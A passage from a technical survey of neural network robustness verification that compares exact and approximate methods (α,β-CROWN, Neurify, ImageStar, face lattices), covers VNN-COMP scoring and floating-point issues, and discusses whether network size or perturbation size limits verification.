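whose least value over a in [−2, 2] is 1 − λ − 2|λ − 0.75|. At λ = 0 this is −0.5, as before. It rises to 0 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.25 at λ = 0.75, then falls back to −0.5 at λ = 1. With the best slope, the verifier proves that y is positive. This is the same 0.25 that the ImageStar reached, but without a linear program.

A large network can have many unstable ReLUs, each with its own slope, so the verifier improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent, much as training improves a network's weights. The verifier can stop at any time, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

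If the neurons' ranges stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles. The verifier has to split to prove the true claim that y stays above 0.4.

### Splitting until the question is settled

Branch and bound divides an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one. For a ReLU network, a case fixes some unstable ReLUs as active or inactive. The verifier drops a case if the bound proves the property for it, and otherwise splits it again.

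For y, one split on f is enough. If f is inactive, it is 0, and h ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0 give y ≥ 2.5. If f is active, it equals 1 + a, and the line h ≥ a − 1 gives

y ≥ (a − 1) − (1 + a) + 2.5 = 0.5.

Both results are above 0.4, so the property holds. The smaller of the two, 0.5, is also the true minimum of y.

Fixing a ReLU's state does not always help by itself. Return to f alone, where the line f ≥ 1 + a allowed a least output of −1. In the active case f equals 1 + a exactly, but the formula for the minimum still lets a range over all of [−2, 2] and returns −1 again. The verifier has to use the fact that the active case only contains inputs with 1 + a ≥ 0. It does so by subtracting a multiple of this quantity, β(1 + a), where β is at least 0. The subtraction can only lower a value that belongs to the case, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

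f ≥ (1 + a) − β(1 + a) = (1 − β)(1 + a)

With β = 1 the bound is 0. The inactive case also gives 0, so one split raises the lower bound from −1 to the true minimum of 0. A lower line with slope 0 would also have given this bound, without a split. α,β-CROWN adds a β of this kind for each split and optimises it along with the slopes.

The multipliers also let the verifier eliminate impossible cases. Suppose it has fixed f as inactive, which requires 1 + a ≤ 0, and h as active, which requires 1 − a ≤ 0. No value of a satisfies both. Adding β times each left side to the lower bound raises it by β(1 + a) + β(1 − a) = 2β. As β grows, the bound eventually exceeds any threshold, so the verifier can drop the case.

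The verifier can split on every ReLU if necessary, so like Reluplex it is complete, apart from numerical error, and takes exponential time in the worst case. The two methods differ in the computation each case requires. A simplex solver works through a case with a long sequence of pivots, while the backward pass consists of matrix multiplications and convolutions that use the same network weights in every case. A graphics processor can therefore bound many cases in one batch, each with its own splits, slopes and multipliers.

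The batches need memory, and pooling layers add to the problem. When Bai and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks with max pooling, its case search needed more than 13 gigabytes of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. They counted every image that required the search as unproved. On the smallest network with ordinary training, α,β-CROWN scored 0% and CAPM 66%. On the same architecture trained against attacks, they scored 37% and 95%. These results compare CAPM with α,β-CROWN's initial bounds, not with the complete verifier. The five-minute limit is also debatable, since CAPM itself averaged 338 seconds per image on the large MNIST network.

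### Developments in 2025 and 2026

*Clip-and-Verify*, a 2025 paper on this kind of verifier, uses linear constraints, such as those from splits, to cut away parts of the input range. In the active case above, 1 + a ≥ 0 shrinks the range of a from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2]. The input of h then lies in [−2, 1] instead of [−3, 1], which also tightens h's upper line. In a deep network, the verifier can use a smaller range to prove that many later ReLUs are stable, so it never has to split on them.

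The 2026 paper on tensor parallelism addresses memory use instead, adapting two techniques from the training of large models to divide the work among several graphics processors. This could allow verification of larger networks, but it does not reduce the number of cases.

A mistake in the rules for a type of layer, or in the code that applies them, can produce false proofs. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) covers using a program to check that the rules of a method such as DeepPoly are sound. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the code. DeepPoly's rules describe one neuron at a time, but fast hardware needs operations on whole layers, so the paper presents Neuton, a system that runs such rules as whole-layer operations.

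*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, published in October 2026, applies the bounds beyond classifiers, to networks that encode images for transmission over a noisy channel and reconstruct them at the other end. It uses DeepPoly's back-substitution and the same closed formula for the final minimum and maximum.

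## What exactness costs and what it gains

Exact verifiers can settle questions that approximate ones leave open, but in the worst case they take exponential time or memory. Only experiments can show whether this trade-off is worthwhile on convolutional networks, and very few results are available for Conv-Reluplex. The abstract of the 2021 paper reports no comparison with approximate reachability analysis. Any assessment of Conv-Reluplex therefore has to rely on tests of related tools.

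### Neurify and the factor of 5,000

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that their verifier, Neurify, was on average 5,000 times as fast as Reluplex. This seems to strongly favor approximation, because Neurify starts by bounding the outputs with linear functions. It uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin, searches for a violation with a linear solver and, like Cnn-Abs, checks any counterexample by running the network on it. If the counterexample is false, Neurify splits the unstable ReLU with the largest estimated influence on the output.

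Neurify is still exact. Like Reluplex, it returns proofs and counterexamples, and on the aircraft networks it decided every property, proving 141 and refuting 37. The speed-up is evidence for using good approximate bounds to help an exact search rather than to replace it.

The paper also describes the figure of 5,000 inconsistently, as an average in the introduction and as a maximum in the experiments section. The ratios vary enormously from property to property, as four of the fifteen show.

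| Property | Reluplex | Neurify | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 220,331 s | 1.5 s | 148,872 |
| 4 | 13,920 s | 55 s | 255 |
| 3 | 35,040 s | 601 s | 58 |
| 2 | 123,420 s | 16,492 s | 7 |

The median ratio is about 1,100 and the mean about 14,000. Across all fifteen properties, Reluplex took 1.5 million seconds in total and Neurify took 19,300, a factor of only 78. The true factors are larger, because Reluplex timed out on some properties and stopped early on property 2. Neurify also ran several threads on an eight-core server, which could explain a small part of the difference.

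These results do not transfer directly to Conv-Reluplex. The networks in the table are fully connected, with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, and speed on five inputs is weak evidence of speed on images. ReluVal, an earlier tool from the same group, repeatedly halves the input ranges. It was about 4,700 times as fast as Reluplex on property 6, but on fully connected digit networks with 784 inputs it always timed out once each pixel could vary by 5 grey levels or more. Neurify settled more queries than Reluplex on these digit networks too, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the two on a convolutional network.

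Conv-Reluplex may also behave quite differently from Reluplex, depending on whether it encodes the convolution and pooling layers in full or searches only the fully connected layers.

Wang and colleagues have useful evidence about convolution from a test that did not involve Reluplex. They ran Neurify on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, once with the linear bounds alone and once with splitting. The table shows how many of 100 images each version left undecided. The perturbation is the largest change to any pixel, evidently in grey levels.

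| Perturbation | Bounds alone | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

At the smallest perturbation, the bounds already settle every image, so splitting gains nothing. At 5, splitting settles 46 more images. At 10 it can do little, and the improvement after that probably comes from counterexamples, which become easier to find as the perturbation grows. Wang and colleagues explain a similar pattern on their fully connected networks the same way.

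(The paper's overview lists 91 proofs and 476 counterexamples for this network, which would contradict that reading. The two numbers have probably changed places. Neurify settled 482 of the 500 queries with perturbations of 5 or less, and it is unlikely that most of those were failures.)

The results were similar on DAVE, a convolutional network that steers a car and has 10,276 ReLUs. The property to verify was that the steering angle changes by less than 30 degrees. With a perturbation of 1, Neurify proved it for five of ten images within an hour each and left the other five undecided. With a perturbation of 8, Neurify refuted it for all ten. An approximate verifier could not have refuted it for any of them, although an ordinary attack might have.

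### One photograph of a bell pepper

NNV can run the exact and the approximate ImageStar methods on the same input set, so comparing them in NNV avoids most of the differences between tools. Tran and colleagues ran both methods on the bell pepper photograph mentioned earlier, using VGG16 and VGG19, and let the strength of the attack on the photograph vary by up to δ. The table gives the VGG19 times for the exact method, then for the approximate one.

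| Share of the attack | δ = 10⁻⁷ | δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 234 s, 72 s | 1,770 s, 197 s | both proved |
| 80% | 67 s, 63 s | 175 s, 201 s | both proved |
| 95% | 73 s, 68 s | 146 s, 122 s | both proved |
| 97% | 77 s, 64 s | 122 s, 107 s | both proved |
| 98% | 68 s, 64 s | 205 s, 107 s | refuted, unknown |
| 99% | 72 s, 68 s | 107 s, 101 s | refuted, unknown |

On VGG16, both methods proved robustness in every case. The exact method took 64 to 68 seconds and the approximate one 59 to 61, so the exact method probably had very little to split.

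The exact method took much less time here than the worst case would suggest. A single case, 50% of the attack with the larger δ, took more than half of its total time on VGG19. Without that case, the exact method took about 30% longer than the approximate one in total, and in one case it was faster. But its running time can rise abruptly. At 50% of the attack, doubling δ made the exact method 7.6 times slower and the approximate one 2.7 times slower.

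The exact method found four counterexamples but produced no additional proofs, since the approximate method proved robustness in every case where the network was robust. The counterexamples may have been easy to find without an exact method. Each perturbation set was a short line segment between two nearly identical images, so running the network on one end of the segment might have revealed the counterexample.

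The exact method's lack of additional proofs does not generalise either. On the aircraft networks, NNV's approximate method failed to prove a true property for ten networks. The test here used only one photograph, and its input set had a single generator, which is the easiest case for both methods.

### One pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph

Yang and colleagues found a much larger gain. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images, let the three colour values of one sensitive pixel vary by up to ε, and allowed each method an hour per image. They compared their exact face-lattice method with both versions of NNV, DeepZ, refined DeepZ, DeepPoly and refined DeepPoly (the k-ReLU method). The table gives the number of images proved robust, along with the total time at ε = 0.05.

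| Method | ε = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Time at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face lattices (exact) | 78 | 35 | 13 | 5 | 7,549 s |
| NNV, exact | 77 | 3 | – | – | 131,138 s |
| DeepPoly, refined | 77 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 186,558 s |
| DeepZ | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,077 s |
| DeepZ, refined | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,383 s |
| DeepPoly | 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 76,720 s |
| NNV, approximate | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29,738 s |

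The face-lattice method also refuted robustness for 22, 65, 83 and 87 images at the four sizes. It timed out on four images at 0.10 and eight at 0.15. It settled every image at 0.01 and 0.05, so its results show exactly how much the approximate methods missed at those sizes.

At 0.01, the approximate methods missed few robust images. DeepZ verified 76 of the 78 and took less than a third as long as the exact method. At 0.05, 35 images were robust. DeepZ quickly returned "unknown" for all of them, while DeepPoly verified five but took ten times as long as the exact method.

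Exactness alone does not explain this advantage, because NNV's exact method ran out of memory from 0.05 onwards on a machine with 128 gigabytes. How a method stores its sets can matter as much as whether the sets are exact. The approximate methods also ranked differently than in the ImageStar paper. Here DeepZ verified ten more images than NNV's approximate method at 0.01, whereas NNV's own version of DeepZ had verified none in that paper.

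The test suits exact methods because it varies only the three values of one pixel. The approximate methods could have taken advantage of this too by dividing the input range. Cutting each of the three ranges at ε = 0.05 into five gives 125 boxes, each as large as the whole perturbation set at ε = 0.01. DeepZ took about 16 seconds per image at that size, so 125 runs would take a little over half an hour, which is within the limit. This might have recovered many of the missing proofs, but it would still have taken about 25 times as long as the exact method, which averaged 75 seconds per image. With 784 independent pixels, neither approach would be practical.

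The number of refuted images is surprisingly high. In another experiment in the same paper, letting a plane's most sensitive pixel vary by 1 moved the two leading scores by only 0.040 on average. It is hard to see how a variation of 0.05 could then cause errors on 65 of 100 images, unless the two experiments used different networks or pixel scales. Yang and colleagues also do not state that the network classified all 100 images correctly to begin with. If it did not, some of the counterexamples are images that it misclassifies even without any variation, though this problem does not affect the proofs.

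### What the competition rewards

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools under common rules on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and there were 3,618 verification problems on 553 networks. The convolutional benchmarks included residual networks for small photographs, with 200 problems each for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and a network for traffic signs. They also included VGG16, with six hours in total for its 18 problems.

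The leading tools listed by Ladner and colleagues all combine exact and approximate methods, so the ranking does not show which of the two is better.

| Place | Tool | Approximate part | Search or exact part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | branch and bound, mixed-integer programs for smaller networks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | branch and bound, mixed-integer programs |
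| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes | branch and bound on inputs or ReLUs |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | abstraction of the network | case search that learns from conflicts, as in a SAT solver |
| 5 | NNV | star sets and zonotopes | exact star sets where possible |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | splitting of inputs and neurons |

NNV uses such a combination. It first tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then tries a fast, loose enclosure, and then a tighter one. It computes exact sets only if the property is still undecided and the network is small enough. Marabou did not take part in 2026, so the ranking contains no direct descendant of Reluplex.

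One entrant, SuperSimple, stopped at approximation. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting cases. Konstantin Kaulen built it as a baseline to show how many problems simple techniques can solve. It entered every benchmark and came ninth, ahead of four tools, at least three of which entered only some of the benchmarks. SuperSimple uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, so the difference between their scores on a given benchmark roughly measures what the case search and the other refinements add. The measure is only rough because α,β-CROWN also tightens its bounds in ways that SuperSimple does not.

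The scoring rules favour tools that give definite answers. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, but a tool that guesses still gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. SobolBox, which came twelfth, comes close to guessing. It samples the network to look for its extreme outputs, and reports the property as proved if none of them violates it. This is an under-approximation, and its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

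When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool reporting it supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised if no other tool finds the failure it missed. Invalid counterexamples are easier to catch. Agate came last, partly because a late bug had corrupted its counterexamples.

A complete algorithm gives a definite answer, but a bug in the program that runs it can make even a proof wrong. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, makes this concern more pressing because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Its high rank shows that it solved many problems, but its code may still contain errors that no competitor happened to expose.

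### Real numbers and rounded ones

The discussion of exact methods so far assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format keeps only 24 binary digits. Subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A convolution adds up many products, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders. One set of weights can therefore define several slightly different functions, none of which is quite the function that an exact verifier analyses.

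For most proofs this makes little difference. If rounding changes each score by at most η, and the verifier proves that the correct class leads every rival by more than 2η, the deployed network still classifies the input correctly. In the example from Cnn-Abs, the exact minimum of the lead was 0.5, far more than any plausible rounding error in such a small network. But when the lead is close to zero, a complete verifier can prove a property that the deployed network violates, or find a counterexample that the deployed network classifies correctly.

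In earlier years, the competition's organisers handled such cases by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. This effectively changed the property being checked, and a true property can become false when its constraints are relaxed. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both could count as correct.

Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie in the perturbation set without any tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can be used against a tool that reported a proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools. Ladner and colleagues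 call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds. Fixing the environment makes the verdict reproducible, but the verdict still depends on that environment.

The verifier also rounds. Wang and colleagues report that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples to property 2 for two aircraft networks that satisfy it. If these two are among the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, not all of the 35 counterexamples they found were genuine.

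Approximate methods have an advantage in handling rounding errors. DeepZ and Neurify round their bounds outwards so that the enclosure contains these errors too. An exact method cannot do this without turning its set into an over-approximation, so a sound approximate proof can be more trustworthy than an "exact" one computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. But not every approximate tool accounts for rounding errors, and some do so only on certain hardware. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors, but do not extend the claim to graphics processors.

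Storing a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory before deployment can change them by much more than a rounding error in a sum. An exact proof about the original network does not apply to the changed one, so the verifier has to analyse the network with the shortened weights or bound the effect of shortening them.

### A test that would settle the dispute

A fair test would use convolutional networks, some with max pooling, that are small enough for a complete verifier to settle nearly every query. An "unknown" from an approximate method could then be classified as a missed proof or a missed counterexample. The comparison by Yang and colleagues meets this condition at its two smaller perturbations, but only for changes to one pixel. The test should vary the number of free pixels and the size of the change separately, since a method that handles three free values well may fail with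 784.

Conv-Reluplex would have to run on the same networks, images and hardware as Marabou, one exact set method and at least two approximate methods. Each should run in its developers' own version, because re-implementations have already produced contradictory rankings. One tool should also run twice, once with its case search on and once with it off. That would measure the value of the search without the differences in programming and hardware use that distort comparisons between tools. Neurify's test on the digit network did this in 2018, but with looser bounds than the best available today.

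Every tool should start with the same attack, so that an exact solver doesn't get credit for counterexamples that a method using much less compute would have found. Independent programs should check each counterexample by running the deployed network on it, and should check proofs where the verifier can produce them. For Conv-Reluplex, a counterexample should count only if it is an actual image and not just a combination of feature values.

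Exact methods would add little in practice, however fast they ran, if the attack and the approximate bounds together settled almost everything that exact methods could. They would add much more if many robust images remained unproved until a tool began to split cases. Even then, Conv-Reluplex would have to settle those images faster than a branch-and-bound tool, or settle some that such a tool could not.

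## Whether network size or perturbation size sets the limit

Researchers often measure progress in verification by the largest network a tool can handle. In their 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues describe VGG16 and VGG19 as networks with more than 100 million parameters, the weights and biases that training adjusts. In their ImageStar paper from the same year, they argue that the size of the input set matters most and that the literature has paid too little attention to it. They say that every method, including their own, can handle large networks only when the perturbation set is small.

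### Two sources of unstable neurons

Network size matters in practice. A verifier that runs out of memory while loading the weights cannot prove anything, however small the perturbation. A larger network also has more neurons that can become unstable, and if the network is deep, the sets computed by an approximate method become looser with each layer.

The argument for perturbation size is that almost any network is easy to verify when the perturbation is small enough. If the perturbation set contains only one image, every neuron has a single value, and the verifier only has to run the network once. If the image can vary by a small enough amount, every neuron stays stable and the whole network acts as one affine map, unless some ReLU's input is exactly zero or two values tie in a pooling window at the original image. "The largest network verified" therefore means little unless the perturbation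 size is stated too.

For a ReLU in the first layer, the point at which it becomes unstable is easy to calculate. Let b₀ be its input on the original image and w₁ to wₙ its weights. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the ReLU is unstable when

ε > |b₀| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

In the running example, b₀ is 1. If only the top right pixel varies, the neuron becomes unstable when ε exceeds 1. If all the pixels vary, the weights add up to 3 and that threshold for ε falls to ⅓. Larger changes and more varying pixels therefore both create unstable neurons.

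Tran and colleagues write that large input sets increase computation time and memory use and give looser results. Unstable neurons contribute to all three problems. An exact method splits its set at each unstable neuron, while the approximate ImageStar method adds a generator and loses some precision. A larger network can also have more unstable neurons, so the dispute is partly about whether enlarging the network or the perturbation adds them faster.

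### What "verified VGG16 and VGG19" meant in 2020

VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, but about 103 million of them are in a single fully connected layer, which is affine and therefore easy for a verifier. Its 13.6 million ReLUs better indicate how hard it could be to verify. In the 2020 tests, almost all of these ReLUs must have been stable.

Tran and colleagues took 20 images of bell peppers and used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that fools the network. If x₀ is the original image and x′ the attacked one, the perturbation set contains the images

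x = x₀ + (l + δ)(x′ − x₀), where 0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ.

The share of the attack, l, was fixed at 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98, and δₘₐₓ was 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Only δ varies, so each set is a short line segment.

On a scale from 0 to 255, no pixel can change by more than 255 × 2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.00005 grey levels, along the segment. Most would change much less. For example, if the attack altered a bright pixel by 5 grey levels, it would change by only 0.000001 along the segment. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a bright pixel's value are about 0.000015 apart, so a computer would usually store the same value for both ends.

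If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image could vary, the set would have 150,528 free variables instead of one. If each value could change by one grey level, every pixel could move about 20,000 times as far as it can along the segment. A proof for the segment still covers infinitely many images, but offers almost no protection against an attacker who can choose which pixels to change.

The ImageStar method proved robustness for 17 of the 20 images (85%) on VGG16 in every setting. On VGG19, it proved all 20 at 96% and 97% of the attack, and 19 at 98%. The polytope method gave the same results on VGG16 and proved between 85% and 100% on VGG19. Loose bounds probably had little to do with the three failures on VGG16, because both methods failed on three images at both sizes of δₘₐₓ. The network may misclassify those images once most of the attack is applied.

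Of the 24 runs, 22 took between 314 and 340 seconds, so the verifier probably spent most of each of these runs on work that did not depend on δ. The other two runs used the polytope method with the larger δₘₐₓ, and took 469 seconds on VGG16 at 98% of the attack and 885 seconds on VGG19 at 96%. The ImageStar method took 333 and 339 seconds in the same two settings. With half the δₘₐₓ, the polytope method took 321 seconds on VGG19 at 96%.

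Tran and colleagues state the limits of this test in their abstract, where they claim robustness only for "a small set of input states". A report that the tool verified a network with more than 100 million parameters is incomplete without that qualification.

### How fast the cost grows

Yang and colleagues measured how the computational demands of their exact face-lattice method grow with perturbation size. They kept the network and the CIFAR-10 image the same and let the three colour values of one pixel vary by up to ε.

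| ε | Sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42,931 | 49 s |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 766 s |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930 s |

The method handled about 1,000 sets per second throughout, so nearly all the extra time came from the extra sets. Yang and colleagues attribute the growth in the number of sets to the volume of the input set, because a larger input set is more likely to cross the boundaries where neurons change state. Increasing ε fivefold multiplies the volume of this three-dimensional box by 125, and the number of sets rose 63-fold.

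A rough calculation shows how few unstable neurons this takes. N flat planes divide a three-dimensional box into at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6

pieces. If each unstable neuron cut the box along one plane, 64 neurons would be enough for the sets at ε = 0.02, and 254 for those at ε = 0.10. (In deeper layers the boundaries bend, so the real numbers may differ.) A fourfold increase in unstable neurons could therefore explain the 63-fold increase in sets.

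If at least 254 values could vary instead of three, the same 254 unstable neurons could produce 2²⁵⁴ pieces. Letting more pixels vary can therefore increase both the number of unstable neurons and the computation each one requires.

Unlike this experiment, the ImageStar tests on MNIST used more than one network. The table gives the total time for 100 images when about 15 pixels per image varied, each between 0 and the value in the column heading.

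| Network | 1.3 grey levels | 2.6 grey levels | 3.8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 s | 28 s | 53 s |
| Medium | 52 s | 257 s | 749 s |
| Large | 67 s | 232 s | 489 s |

Tripling the perturbation range made verification 3 to 14 times slower, depending on the network. Replacing the small network with the large one made it 4 to 9 times slower. Both network size and perturbation range therefore matter, but the large network took less time than the medium one at the two wider ranges. The number of images proved robust stayed at 87 for the small network and 99 for each of the other two at every range.

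Using hybrid zonotopes, Zhang and Xu found a stronger effect of the perturbation. From their mildest setting to their hardest, the time per image rose 3.4-fold on the small network and 4.5-fold on the large one. At the same setting, the large network took only 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as the small one. The share of images proved robust fell by about 17 percentage points as the perturbation grew, but differed by less than half a point between the networks. Some of this fall may be a real loss of robustness, because the harder settings blacken more of the digit and make it harder to recognise.

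The number of neurons is also an imperfect measure of network size. In the Cnn-Abs experiments, Marabou solved far fewer queries on a network with three convolution layers than on one with two, although both had about 4,600 neurons and faced the same perturbations.

### Large networks in 2025 and 2026

VGG16 has been a test case for a decade, from the experiments in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) to the competition's benchmarks as listed by Ladner and colleagues in 2026. The network's size has not changed in that time, so progress on this benchmark has come through much larger input sets.

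*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the 2022 benchmark's problems as ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes in more than 95,000 input values, almost two thirds of the total. The organisers did not let every value vary because the program that read the problem files could not handle specifications that large. The description does not give the size of the changes, so even a solved problem with 95,000 values that can vary could involve a very small perturbation.

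StarV's 2025 proof for VGG16 is a clearer advance because 3,000 pixels were free to vary, compared with a single free variable in 2020, although each pixel varied by only a tiny amount.

*FocusBranch* (2026) studies another kind of perturbation, in which an attacker can change only a few pixels but can choose which ones. A 28 by 28 image has 80 million possible sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The verifier proved robustness in 99.8% of the candidate cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five.

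The true decline is probably steeper, because the results for four and five pixels leave out two of the hardest networks. The largest network by far and a CIFAR-10 network, where three pixels contain nine colour values, were tested only with three pixels because their bounds were already loose at that size. In these tests, perturbation size limits what can be proved on a given network, but which perturbations are worth trying also depends on the network.

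### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also reduce the number of unstable neurons by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to classify the original image correctly, and adversarial training does the same for an attacked copy. Training for provable robustness uses the whole perturbation set. For each training image, the program encloses all possible outputs, finds the lowest score for the correct class and the highest scores for the other classes, and adjusts the weights to improve this worst case.

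This favours networks with tight enclosures. In the first layer, training can stabilise a neuron by moving its input b₀ away from zero or by shrinking its weights. Kaulen and colleagues report that CORA, a competition entrant, can train networks with such enclosures. It uses zonotopes, which it passes through the network in batches on a graphics processor.

Tests by Tjeng and colleagues show how much training can affect verification time. With the same architecture and the same perturbation of 0.1, a network trained for provable robustness had less than a quarter as many unstable neurons as an adversarially trained one, and verification was almost 40 times as fast. A network with ten times as many ReLUs, also trained for provable robustness, was still faster to verify than the smaller adversarially trained network.

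Training a network to be easy to verify often lowers its accuracy. A stable ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with few unstable neurons is close to affine around each image and may be less able to separate similar classes. A network that always answers "7" is robust and trivial to verify, but useless. The large residual network that α,β-CROWN settled so quickly was only 29% accurate. Verification results for specially trained networks should therefore always be reported with the networks' accuracy.

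Such training also targets a chosen perturbation size and may help much less with larger ones. It cannot help someone who has to verify a finished network without changing it.

### Trading certainty for scale

Probabilistic reachability, the approach behind NNV's probabilistic mode, avoids unstable neurons altogether by treating the network as a black box. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply it to networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They choose a probability distribution over the perturbation set of one image and then proceed in three steps:

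1. Draw 4,000 perturbed images, run the network on them, and form the smallest convex set that contains the outputs. (To make this practical, they first compress the outputs to fewer dimensions.)
2. Draw another 8,000 images and measure how far the network's output for each one lies from that set.
3. Ignore the largest error and enlarge the set enough to cover all the others.

At most one of the 8,000 outputs then lies outside the enlarged set. If the set missed more than 0.1% of the distribution, at least eight outputs would fall outside it on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 0.3%. The method therefore guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, that a new image from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. This guarantee covers all the output pixels at once, so it does not weaken as their number grows.

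The guarantee does not cover every image in the perturbation set, and it depends on the distribution from which images are sampled. Suppose each of 784 pixels varies independently and uniformly. The chance that a random image has every pixel in the top 5% of its range is 0.05⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁰²⁰. Sampling will practically never produce such an image, but an attack can produce one by pushing every pixel to its limit. The guarantee can therefore hold even when an attacker can easily find a counterexample, so it cannot establish robustness against attacks. It suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided the sampling distribution resembles the real noise.

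In return, the method can handle much larger problems. Hashemi and colleagues let the whole image vary on three networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters, and average running times ranged from 5.6 to 18.3 minutes. For a network with 65.9 million parameters, they used a simpler version that took 3.5 minutes, but it encloses the outputs in a box and guarantees only 99% coverage. The size of the perturbation has little effect on the running time, although a larger one can spread the outputs so widely that the method can no longer determine whether a pixel's class is stable.

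Some of the best evidence that perturbation size sets the limit comes from an earlier version of the method, which replaced the large network with a small ReLU network and used NNV to compute the small network's reachable set. When Hashemi and colleagues tried it with their larger perturbation sets, NNV ran out of time or memory even though the network it was analysing was small, so the obstacle here was the size of the perturbation set.

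### Measuring both kinds of size

Testing a range of networks on the same perturbation sets could settle much of the dispute. The networks should share one design and training method, and vary first in width and then in depth. The perturbation sets should leave 1, 10, 100 or all pixels free, with changes ranging from a fraction of a grey level to several. Every set should include the original image, so that a harder setting does not also mean a less recognisable picture.

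For every combination, the researchers would record how many images the verifier proved robust, refuted or left undecided, as well as the time, memory and number of unstable neurons. They could then compare how much more time and memory verification takes when the network doubles in size and when the perturbation does. If the number of unstable neurons predicted time and memory equally well across all combinations, network size and perturbation size would matter mainly through their effect on that number. If large networks remained harder to verify even with equally many unstable neurons and free pixels, network size would also limit verification directly.

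Most of the combinations missing from the published results pair a large network with a large perturbation. Testing them may produce many timeouts, but a timeout at a stated size is more informative than a proof for a perturbation too small to matter. A useful common measure would be the largest reasonably accurate network for which a tool can prove most images robust when every pixel may change by one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.
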